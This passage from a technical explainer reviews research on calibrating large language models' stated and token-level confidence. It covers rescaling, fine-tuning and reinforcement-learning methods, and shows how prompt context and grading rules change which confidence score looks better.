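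Standard software for temperature scaling expects a neural network's raw scores. *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (Wang, Szarvas and colleagues, 2024) shows that entering stated probabilities instead distorts them. Before any temperature is applied, a stated 0.99 becomes 0.73 when there are two options, and no probability can exceed 0.044 when there are 60. Taking the logarithms of the probabilities first avoids the problem and gives the formula above.

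### How much rescaling adds to a better prompt

Tian and colleagues fitted a temperature on a fifth of their answers, tested it on the rest, and repeated this for each fifth. For the science questions in SciQ, each fit used 200 marked answers, and the temperatures were fairly stable. The table gives the results for gpt-3.5-turbo.

| Confidence score | ECE before rescaling | ECE after | Brier score after |
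|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples (label probability) | 0.256 | 0.180 | 0.223 |
| One stated guess | 0.234 | 0.084 | 0.214 |
| Two stated guesses | 0.132 | 0.050 | 0.201 |
| Four stated guesses | 0.065 | 0.051 | 0.209 |

Asking for four guesses instead of one lowered the ECE by 0.169 before rescaling, but by only 0.033 after it. So about four fifths of the prompt's apparent advantage could also be gained by rescaling with 200 marked answers. The prompt is still useful when there are no marked answers, since four guesses without rescaling had a lower ECE than one guess with rescaling.

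Before rescaling, sampling agreement was about as badly calibrated as a single stated guess, but rescaling improved it much less. This is probably because ten identical replies give a score of exactly 1, which no temperature can change. The Brier scores after rescaling, which also reflect how well each method separates right answers from wrong ones, are much closer together. The large gap in ECE is therefore due more to the kind of correction than to a difference in that ability.

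Rescaling doesn't always lower ECE, even on similar questions. On TriviaQA, the ECE for one stated guess rose from 0.068 to 0.076. There was little error to remove, and the fitting minimizes the logarithmic penalty, not ECE. On TruthfulQA, the ECE fell only from 0.389 to 0.256. The model probably got fewer than half of these questions right, and temperature scaling can't move a score from above 0.5 to below it.

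Labelled answers can also be used to set the probability that a phrase such as "Likely" stands for. When Tian and colleagues replaced the probability their public survey gave each phrase with the accuracy they observed for it, GPT-4's ECE on SciQ fell from 0.148 to 0.028. Their AUC, a different measure from AUROC, changed from 0.835 to 0.828.

### Why a correction may not carry over

A fitted function is based on the gap between confidence and accuracy on one set of questions. Suppose a function fitted on trivia lowers Model A's confidence from 0.9 to 0.6. On a hard exam where the model gets 20% right, it is still overconfident by 0.4. On an easy quiz where it gets 90% right, the correction makes it underconfident by 0.3, although its original confidence matched its accuracy.

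Wang and colleagues asked models to state a probability for every possible label of a text, then fitted a temperature for each set of texts. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the best temperature on film reviews was 0.64, so its stated probabilities were underconfident. On a set of requests with 60 possible intents, the best temperature was 1.67, so they were overconfident. For a choice between two labels, a temperature of 0.64 turns a stated 0.90 into 0.97, and a temperature of 1.67 turns it into 0.79.

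The best correction can also change with the model or its settings. On the film reviews, Claude 2's best temperature was 1.12, so a correction fitted to it would have made the already underconfident Claude 3 Sonnet even less confident. When Wang and colleagues changed only how randomly Claude 3 Sonnet picked its tokens, its best temperature for the 60 intents moved from 1.67 to 1.33. These are separate fits, so they show the risk of reusing a correction but don't measure how much harm it would do. Moon's abstention test is more direct evidence, since scores corrected on TriviaQA did badly on PopQA.

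### Combining the answers to several prompts

Rescaling a single confidence score doesn't change how it ranks the answers, but labelled answers can also train software to combine several scores, which can change the ranking. In *DirEAG*, Xu, Zhu and Gao (2026) gave a model each mathematics problem with five prompts, ranging in tone from cautious to highly confident. Each reply contained an answer and a stated confidence.

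Their method first applies a Platt correction to each stated confidence, with a separate shift for each prompt, so that 90% after a confident prompt can count for less than 90% after a cautious one. It then adds up the support for each answer $a$, and for the possibility $\varnothing$ that all the answers are wrong:

$$s(a) = c + \sum_{\ell:\,a_\ell = a} w_\ell\, q_\ell, \qquad s(\varnothing) = c + \beta + \gamma \sum_{\ell} w_\ell (1 - q_\ell)$$

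Here $q_\ell$ is the corrected confidence from prompt $\ell$, and $w_\ell$ is the weight of that prompt. The method learns the weights and the constants $c$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ from labelled answers. Suppose four prompts lead to the answer 42, with corrected confidences of 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, and a fifth leads to 48, with a corrected confidence of 0.4. If every weight is 1, $c = 0.1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the support is 2.9 for 42, 0.5 for 48 and 1.0 for neither. Dividing 2.9 by the total of 4.4 gives 42 a 0.66 share of the support. A final Platt correction converts this share into an estimated chance of being right.

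In an ablation, which removes one part of a method at a time, the final step cut the ECE from 0.428 to 0.028 for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K. The AUROC was 0.862 with and without that step.

The stated confidences added little beyond a count of the answers. Xu and colleagues tested a version that ignored the confidences, counted how often each answer appeared and applied the same final correction. Averaged over three models and three question sets, the full method's AUROC was only about 0.01 higher, although the gain reached 0.04 for Gemma 2 on GSM-Hard. Xiong and colleagues had argued that stated confidences help most when sampling many replies is impractical, because they are finer-grained than a count of a few replies. This test used only five replies, yet the benefit on these problems seems small.

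DirEAG also had the advantage of using marked answers, which its rivals did not. SteerConf, an earlier method that combines the same five replies by a fixed rule, had a worse ECE than DirEAG in all nine combinations of model and question set but a better AUROC in eight. The two methods sometimes chose different answers, so their AUROCs aren't perfectly comparable. On GSM8K, simply measuring Qwen's agreement across five samples gave an ECE of 0.017 and an accuracy of 92.7%, both better than DirEAG's 0.028 and 89.1%. DirEAG's strongest result is that its Brier score was always better than that of a constant confidence equal to its accuracy, so its scores do separate some right answers from wrong ones. But Xu and colleagues fitted and tested it on the same kinds of problem, so it's unclear whether it would work on new subjects.

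### Training a model to state better numbers

Fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, can change both how confident a model is and which answers get high confidence. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B. They sampled several answers to each training question and measured how often the most common answer appeared. They then checked how often answers with that level of agreement were right. If answers with 90% agreement were right 60% of the time, the model learned to give its most common answer with about 60% confidence.

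After training, the model needs only one reply to produce its score. These are the results for GPT-4.1-mini after training on three question sets together:

| Question set | Used in training? | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Yes | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| GSM8K | Yes | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| TriviaQA | Yes | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
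| TruthfulQA | No | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | No | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| LegalBench (law) | No | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

On new questions from the training sets, AUROC rose by 0.11 to 0.24, which no rescaling of the original stated confidence could have achieved. Accuracy hardly changed, so the model had become better at judging much the same answers. On unfamiliar sets AUROC rose by only 0.04 to 0.06, and on TruthfulQA the confidence levels became less accurate even though they ranked the answers better. The baseline on GSM8K was also unusually bad. An overconfident model can have an ECE of 0.75 only if it gets at most about a quarter of the answers right, far below what such models achieve when they write out their working.

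The labels again changed the level of confidence but not the ranking of answers. Steyvers and colleagues trained another version directly on sampling agreement, without converting it to accuracy. Its AUROCs on the three familiar sets were 0.69, 0.78 and 0.87, slightly higher than with the conversion. But its ECEs were high, at 0.31, 0.40 and 0.25, because the model had learned to report its consistency, which overstates its accuracy.

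In another task, the model saw two questions and chose the one it was more likely to answer correctly. Training a model to rate its confidence in single answers didn't reliably improve these comparisons, or vice versa. Perhaps the model learns to give one kind of reply rather than a general skill of judging itself. Training on both tasks raised GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC for single answers to 0.76 on TruthfulQA, 0.79 on MetaMedQA and 0.66 on LegalBench. Joint training also helped Llama with single answers, but its comparisons on unfamiliar sets were slightly worse than after training on comparisons alone.

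Teaching a model to state how often its sampled answers agree can also fail. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a negative result for Gemma 3 4B from a pre-registered experiment, and a fix that the researchers devised only afterwards.

### Choosing a different target

In *From Sampling to Cognition*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) argue that the share of right answers among repeated samples is too crude a target. A model scores zero whether it gives the same wrong answer ten times or ten different wrong answers, although it seems much more confident in the first case. Their method, CogAlign, trains a model towards a target that depends on how the wrong answers are spread.

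If $A$ is the share of right answers, $u$ the share of "I don't know" replies and $E$ the entropy of the errors on a scale from 0 to 1, the target at their default setting is:

$$\text{target} = \begin{cases} 0.25\,(1-u)(1-E) & \text{if } A = 0 \\ A + 0.25\,(1-A)\,E & \text{if } A > 0 \end{cases}$$

Ten identical wrong answers get a target of 0.25, and ten different wrong answers get 0. Giving a repeated mistake the higher target fits the aim of describing the model's apparent beliefs, but a user who wants warnings about errors would prefer 0 in both cases.

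CogAlign still worked well. Compared with an ordinary confidence prompt, it lowered Llama-3-8B's average ECE on the two training subjects from 0.265 to 0.075 and raised its average AUROC from 0.594 to 0.642. For Mistral-7B, ECE fell from 0.273 to 0.078 and AUROC rose from 0.610 to 0.727. Training on the plain share of right answers gave AUROCs of 0.614 for Llama and 0.702 for Mistral, so most of Mistral's AUROC gain didn't depend on the new target.

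Li and colleagues report that average ECE fell from 0.254 to 0.064 and average AUROC rose from 0.565 to 0.673 across six question sets, four of them unfamiliar. The two familiar sets alone could not account for changes that large, so much of the benefit must have carried over to the unfamiliar ones.

### Rewarding a model for judging itself

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) instead train for faithfulness, which means that the confidence stated in each sentence should match how consistently the model repeats the claim. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to a question, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Here the score depends mainly on faithfulness, and less on correctness, calibration and format.

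The new step asks the model to predict what share of its confidence numbers are faithful. If $F_{\text{pred}}$ is the prediction and $F_{\text{gold}}$ the measured share, the quality of the prediction is:

$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{pred}} - F_{\text{gold}})^2$$

A model that predicts 0.9 when the true share is 0.5 gets $Z = 0.84$. When a reply is more faithful than average, training multiplies the part of its advantage that comes from faithfulness by $1 + Z$. Training therefore reinforces a faithful reply more strongly if the model also predicted its faithfulness accurately.

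Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 questions from PopQA and tested on ten question sets, nine of which were not used in training. The table shows average faithfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. It includes MetaFaith, the system prompt that describes a self-aware model, as the prompting baseline.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 0.63 |
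| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| With metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 0.83 |

Qwen's results show why tests on unfamiliar questions are necessary. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised its faithfulness on PopQA from 0.53 to 0.75 but lowered its average over all ten sets, with a drop from 0.54 to 0.20 on one of them. With the feedback, both models scored at least 0.81 on every set. Liu and colleagues trained on the questions for which the model had rated itself best or worst. When they picked questions at random instead, Qwen's accuracy fell from 55% to 23%.

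Confidence can become more faithful without becoming a better guide to errors. Unlike faithfulness, the Brier score depends on accuracy. For Llama's sampling agreement, it was 0.20 after ordinary reinforcement learning and a worse 0.26 with the feedback.

### What the trained models learn

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tested whether training teaches a model to recognize the errors it makes consistently. They trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability each would give to the right option. A linear probe, a simple function of the network's internal activity, produced the prediction.

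Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with this probability. After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 on topics held out from training. This comparison overstates the effect of training, because the source of the confidence estimate also changed from a number in the models' text to a reading from inside the network.

The entropy of the option probabilities is a better baseline because it requires no training. Yax and colleagues scaled it so that 1 means all the probability is on one option and 0 means an even spread. When they trained Qwen3.5-9B on some medical topics and tested it on others, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with this score and 0.81 with the true probability. The probe had mostly learned to predict how concentrated the model's answers were, and it gave high confidence to many questions on which the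 model reliably chose the same wrong option.

Arithmetic gave the opposite result. Qwen's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the true probability on held-out problems, which were very similar to the training problems. But when Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the predictions again followed how concentrated the answers were. Predictions for individual questions were closer to true accuracy when the question resembled the training data.

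These results suggest that a model learns to judge how consistent its own answers are, which works on any subject, and learns from the marks which familiar kinds of question it tends to get wrong. Only the second skill can expose a confident mistake, and it didn't transfer to new subjects. The tests covered small models that answered without written reasoning, so larger models might do better. For the museum's opening year, though, training on marked answers about medicine would probably lower the confidence of a model that alternates between 1912 and 1921, and leave it high for a model that always answers 1921.

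## Why comparisons of stated and token confidence disagree

Researchers disagree about whether a model's stated confidence or its token confidence is the better guide to its errors. Tian and colleagues got better calibration from stated confidence than from agreement among repeated answers, whereas Xiong and colleagues found agreement better at identifying errors. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024) found token confidence better than stated confidence for all four models tested. Differences in models and questions explain some of this disagreement, but two researchers can also reach opposite conclusions about the same answers from the same model.

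### A case for token confidence

Ni and colleagues gave Llama 2, Mistral and two versions of GPT-3.5 factual questions that people had typed into Google. They prompted each model for a short answer followed by "certain" or "uncertain". For the token score, they averaged the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens and treated the model as confident if the average was above a threshold. They chose the threshold that worked best on a fifth of the questions, using answers already marked right or wrong.

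The table shows how often each method assigned high confidence to a right answer or low confidence to a wrong one on the remaining questions. The last column shows the result of assigning low confidence to every answer, which follows from the models' accuracy.

| Model | Stated confidence (%) | Token confidence (%) | Doubting every answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45.1 | 72.5 | 70.4 |
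| Mistral 7B | 62.6 | 71.9 | 70.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 51.8 | 65.5 | 59.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.5 | 67.4 | 57.7 |

Token confidence beat stated confidence by 9 to 27 percentage points. But the models got most of the questions wrong, so judging every answer wrong would also have beaten stated confidence, and for Llama 2 and Mistral it would have done nearly as well as token confidence. The researchers used marked answers to set a threshold for token confidence that suited the high error rate, but they didn't adjust stated confidence in this way. Token confidence also had some advantage in ranking answers, since it generally correlated more strongly with correctness even without a threshold.

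The two scores often disagreed about individual answers, with rank correlations of only 0.13 to 0.38, so they may contain different information. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examines whether stated confidence is just a readout of the token probabilities or a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites work that supports the second possibility by showing that a model's internal activity explained differences in stated confidence that log-probabilities did not. If stated confidence is a separate evaluation, neither score is a faulty copy of the other, and the better one could depend on the model, the questions, and how the researcher measures the scores.

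### The same answers in different contexts

A token's probability depends on the text before it, so anyone who computes token confidence has to choose a scoring context, the text that precedes the answer when the probabilities are computed. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (earlier titled *Asking Is Not Enough*), Kim and Kang (2026) measured how much this choice matters.

They tested five open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The questions came from TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and four subjects of MMLU, which gave 20 combinations of model and question set. They used Tian and colleagues' one-guess prompt to have each model give a short guess after the word "Guess:" and then the probability that the guess is correct.

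Kim and Kang then kept the answer, its stated confidence and its mark as right or wrong fixed. They changed only the context in which they measured token confidence, the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. Suppose a model guessed that a museum opened in 1912 and stated a probability of 0.9. The software can measure the probability of "1912" after the original prompt or after the question alone, where the model never produced that answer.

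The table gives averages over the 20 combinations. The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.702 throughout, because nothing about it changed.

| Text before the answer | Mean token confidence | AUROC of token confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| Question, with the reply starting "Answer:" | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| Instruction to give only a short guess, with the reply starting "Answer:" | 0.562 | 0.722 |
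| Confidence prompt without the request for a probability, with the reply starting "Guess:" | 0.663 | 0.759 |
| Full confidence prompt, with the reply starting "Guess:" | 0.732 | 0.757 |

When token confidence is measured after the bare question, stated confidence is better at separating right answers from wrong ones, by 0.134. But token confidence is better by 0.055 when it is measured after the full prompt that produced the answers. Rescaling alone couldn't have caused this change, because token confidence ranked the answers better after the full prompt than after the bare question in all 20 combinations.

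Kim and Kang count a flip when the better score differs between these two contexts and the 95% intervals rule out a tie in both. Eight of the 20 combinations flipped on ECE, and eight on AUROC. Without the interval requirement, the AUROC count rises to 13.

The average ECE of token confidence was almost the same after the bare question (0.309) and the full prompt (0.308), even though the model was usually underconfident in the first case and always overconfident in the second. The averages are similar because the full prompt helps when accuracy is high and hurts when it is low. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. If a model is right 70% of the time, the bare question's average confidence of 0.149 gives an ECE of at least 0.55, while the full prompt's 0.732 might give one as low as 0.03. If the model is right 30% of the time, the minimums are 0.15 and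 0.43.

The results followed this pattern. Token confidence was better calibrated after the full prompt in eight of the ten combinations where accuracy was above 50%, and in none where it was below 50%. Across all 20 combinations, changing the context moved the difference in ECE between stated and token confidence by an average of 0.287, almost as much as the average size of that difference after the bare question (0.304).

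### Why a short-answer instruction matters so much

In Kim and Kang's ablation, asking for a probability did not improve how well token confidence ranked answers, as it might have if the request had made the model reflect on its answer. With the reply starting "Guess:", adding the request changed the AUROC by −0.002. It did affect calibration, raising the average token confidence from 0.663 to 0.732.

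When the reply started with "Answer:", the instruction to give only a short guess raised AUROC by 0.173, out of a total rise of 0.208 between the second and last rows of the table. When the researchers first replaced "Answer:" with "Guess:", the same instruction added 0.109. Because its contribution depends on the order of the changes, Kim and Kang don't assign a fixed share of the improvement to any one part of the prompt.

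A likely explanation is that chat models often reply in a full sentence when the prompt contains only a question. Suppose a model is 90% sure that a museum opened in 1912, but starts its reply with a year only 10% of the time. The probability of "1912" as the first token will be about 0.09. On another question, the model is only 50% sure of a name but starts with a name 40% of the time, so the name gets 0.20. The less certain answer ranks higher because the score depends on both the model's confidence and its choice of wording. An instruction to give only the answer removes most of the effect of wording, and the scores move towards 0.9 and 0.5.

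Two other results fit this explanation. When Kim and Kang gave the models the answer options for SciQ and MMLU and requested only a letter, both prompts already required a short reply. Switching prompts changed the difference in AUROC between stated and token confidence by only 0.043 on average, and never changed which had the higher AUROC. The effect was also weaker in the base versions of the five models, which had no instruction tuning. The average change was 0.140 on ECE and 0.137 on AUROC, compared with 0.287 and 0.189 for the tuned models, and token AUROC rose in only nine of 20 combinations. Base models may be less likely to put their answers in sentences. But they often ignored the requested format, and Kim and Kang could use only 12% of the replies from one of them, so this comparison is less reliable.

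Changing the context changed the result of the comparison between stated and token confidence at least as much in tuned models with 14 to 72 billion parameters as in smaller ones. The experiments don't cover closed models or models that reason before answering. Token probabilities are a separate problem in models that reason first, because those for the final answer are close to 1.

When a score decides whether to show a model's own answer, it makes sense to compute the score in the context of the prompt that produced the answer. Providers that return log-probabilities with a reply already use this context. Kim and Kang tested this choice on a second set of answers, which the models had generated from the short-answer instruction alone. Token AUROC was highest in the prompt that had produced the answers, at 0.775, compared with 0.730 in the confidence prompt and 0.573 after the bare question.

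A token score is harder to interpret when the answer came from a person or a different prompt. When scored in the confidence prompt, answers generated with that prompt scored 0.187 higher on average than answers the same model had given to the short-answer instruction. When scored after the question alone, the two sets scored almost the same. A threshold that works for a model's own replies could therefore reject too many answers from other sources.

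### How the grading rule changes the winner

Whether an answer counts as correct can also depend on the researcher's scoring rule. Kim and Kang normally marked an answer right if it matched an accepted answer or if either one contained the other. If the accepted answer is "1912", "in 1912" is correct under this rule but wrong under the stricter exact-match rule.

The researchers left TruthfulQA out of this comparison because its answers almost never matched exactly. On the other three sets, scoring by exact match lowered average accuracy from 49% to 39%. It also shifted the ECE comparison by 0.181 in favour of token confidence after the bare question, but the shift was only 0.005 after the confidence prompt.

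The difference arises because stated confidence was too high, while token confidence after the bare question was usually too low. For example, if a model's stated confidence averages 0.85 and its token confidence averages 0.15, their gaps from an accuracy of 49% are nearly equal, at 0.36 and 0.34. If stricter grading lowers accuracy to 39%, the gaps become 0.46 and 0.24, and token confidence looks much better even though neither score has changed. After the confidence prompt, both scores were too high, so stricter grading increased both errors about equally.

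The grading rule affected AUROC much less, changing it by about 0.03 on average in either context. Other choices mattered less than the context. Using the probability of the answer's first token instead of the geometric mean changed the ECE comparison by 0.05 to 0.06, and using different ways to estimate calibration error changed it by at most 0.027 on average.

### Stated confidence also depends on the wording

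Stated confidence has no scoring context in this sense, but it changes with how an answer is worded. Kim and Kang started a model's reply with "Guess:" and an answer they chose, then let the model write only the probability. TriviaQA lists several accepted names for many answers. Stated confidence was 0.114 higher for the main listed name than for the first alternative, although both were correct. The models also used the main name far more often in their own answers, so familiar wording may raise stated confidence.

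The models were poor at telling a right answer from a plausible wrong one that another model had given to the same question. The right answer got only 0.056 more confidence on average. It got more in 32% of pairs, less in 22% and the same in 46%. On TriviaQA, when the first alternative name was used as the right answer, the wrong answer got slightly more confidence. The models could still reject absurd answers. When Kim and Kang paired a question with the answer to a different one, the average confidence was 0.183.

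When a model had answered a question incorrectly, it gave its own wrong answer about as much confidence as the correct one, and 0.044 more than another model's wrong answer. The prompt didn't say who had written any of the answers, so the difference didn't come from labelling one as the model's own. The model may give higher confidence to answers it already assigns a high probability.

These results make the AUROC of 0.702 for stated confidence less reassuring. In Xia and colleagues' simulation, a score that reflected only each question's difficulty had a higher AUROC. Such a score would help a user decide which questions to look up, but not whether the museum opened in 1912 or 1921.

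Xia and colleagues also tested whether rewording a prompt changes confidence when the answer keeps the same meaning. For each question, they calculated the standard deviation of the confidence scores across prompts. Their robustness score is 1 minus the average of these standard deviations over $N$ questions:

$$\text{robustness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{Std}(c_{i1}, c_{i2}, \dots)$$

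Here $c_{i1}$, $c_{i2}$ and so on are the scores for question $i$ under the different prompts. If four prompts give 0.95, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, the standard deviation is about 0.06, which makes the robustness for that question 0.94.

Stated confidence had a robustness of 0.986 when the researchers reworded the prompt that requested the answer, but 0.913 when they reworded the later prompt that requested the confidence. The average standard deviation therefore rose about sixfold, from 0.014 to 0.087. This makes sense because, as long as the answer stays the same, rewording the first prompt leaves the request for confidence almost identical.

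The seven confidence prompts differed in their scale (0 to 1, 0% to 100% or 0 to 10), their key word ("probability", "confidence" or "certainty"), and whether they offered phrases such as "Likely" instead of numbers. Switching to phrases had more effect than changing the scale or the key word, and larger models' results varied less across prompts. Some of the variation comes from converting phrases into numbers, since even "Almost certain" counts as only 0.95.

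A model that always states 95% would have a perfect robustness of 1, so high robustness isn't evidence of good self-assessment. The measure also covers only the wordings that a researcher tries. In the same study, the probability of the answer's tokens had a robustness of about 0.95, whereas Kim and Kang found huge changes. The prompts may explain the difference, because every answer prompt that Xia and colleagues used demanded a concise reply, and none resembled the bare question that caused the changes Kim and Kang found.

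### Checks before accepting a claimed gain

A reader should first check that the confidence score and the mark of right or wrong refer to the same answer. If a model says 1921 and the answer key says 1912, scoring the probability of "1912" relies on the answer key, which a real user doesn't have. When Kim and Kang deliberately made this mistake, the average AUROC of token confidence rose in every context, and the score that looked better changed in four to seven of the 20 combinations. If the two methods score different answers, as they do when a new prompt also changes what the model says, part of the gain may come from more accurate answers rather than better self-assessment.

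Knowing the full prompt is more useful than knowing only whether it asked for confidence. Two prompts that didn't ask for it, the question alone and the short-answer instruction, led to different winners in four combinations on ECE and three on AUROC. Kim and Kang also reviewed 12 published comparisons, which contained 15 scoring methods. Of the 11 methods whose scoring context was clearly described, six used prompts that didn't ask for confidence and five used prompts that did. The review shows that researchers have no common standard, although it wasn't a representative survey.

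A comparison should report accuracy alongside both ECE and AUROC. If only ECE improves, the result should be compared with giving every answer the model's average accuracy as its confidence. If one method uses marked answers to set a threshold or rescale its scores, the other method should use them too. Otherwise, any advantage may come only from the marked answers, as much of it does in Ni and colleagues' result.

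Any such correction is also specific to the context in which it was fitted. Kim and Kang fitted a step function to token confidence after the confidence prompt, then applied it to the same answers after the bare question. The Brier score was 0.124 worse than with a function fitted after the bare question. Transferring a function in the other direction made the score 0.149 worse. Even when they fitted a separate function in each context, the Brier score was 0.170 after the confidence prompt and 0.196 after the bare question, so rescaling didn't remove the whole difference.

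To judge a small gain, readers also need a confidence interval for the difference between the two methods on the same answers. Kim and Kang resampled the answers 10,000 times and recomputed the results for both scores each time. Separate intervals for each method are less useful because an unusual batch of questions tends to raise or lower both methods' results together. Researchers who try many prompts should choose the best one using different questions from those behind their reported results.

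Finally, the test should match how people will use the model. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2026) gave GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 factual questions with and without web search. Search raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 52% to 85% and GPT-5's from 76% to 91%, but it worsened the calibration of stated confidence in all four models. A confidence prompt that worked well without search could therefore mislead users when the assistant looks up the museum's opening year online.
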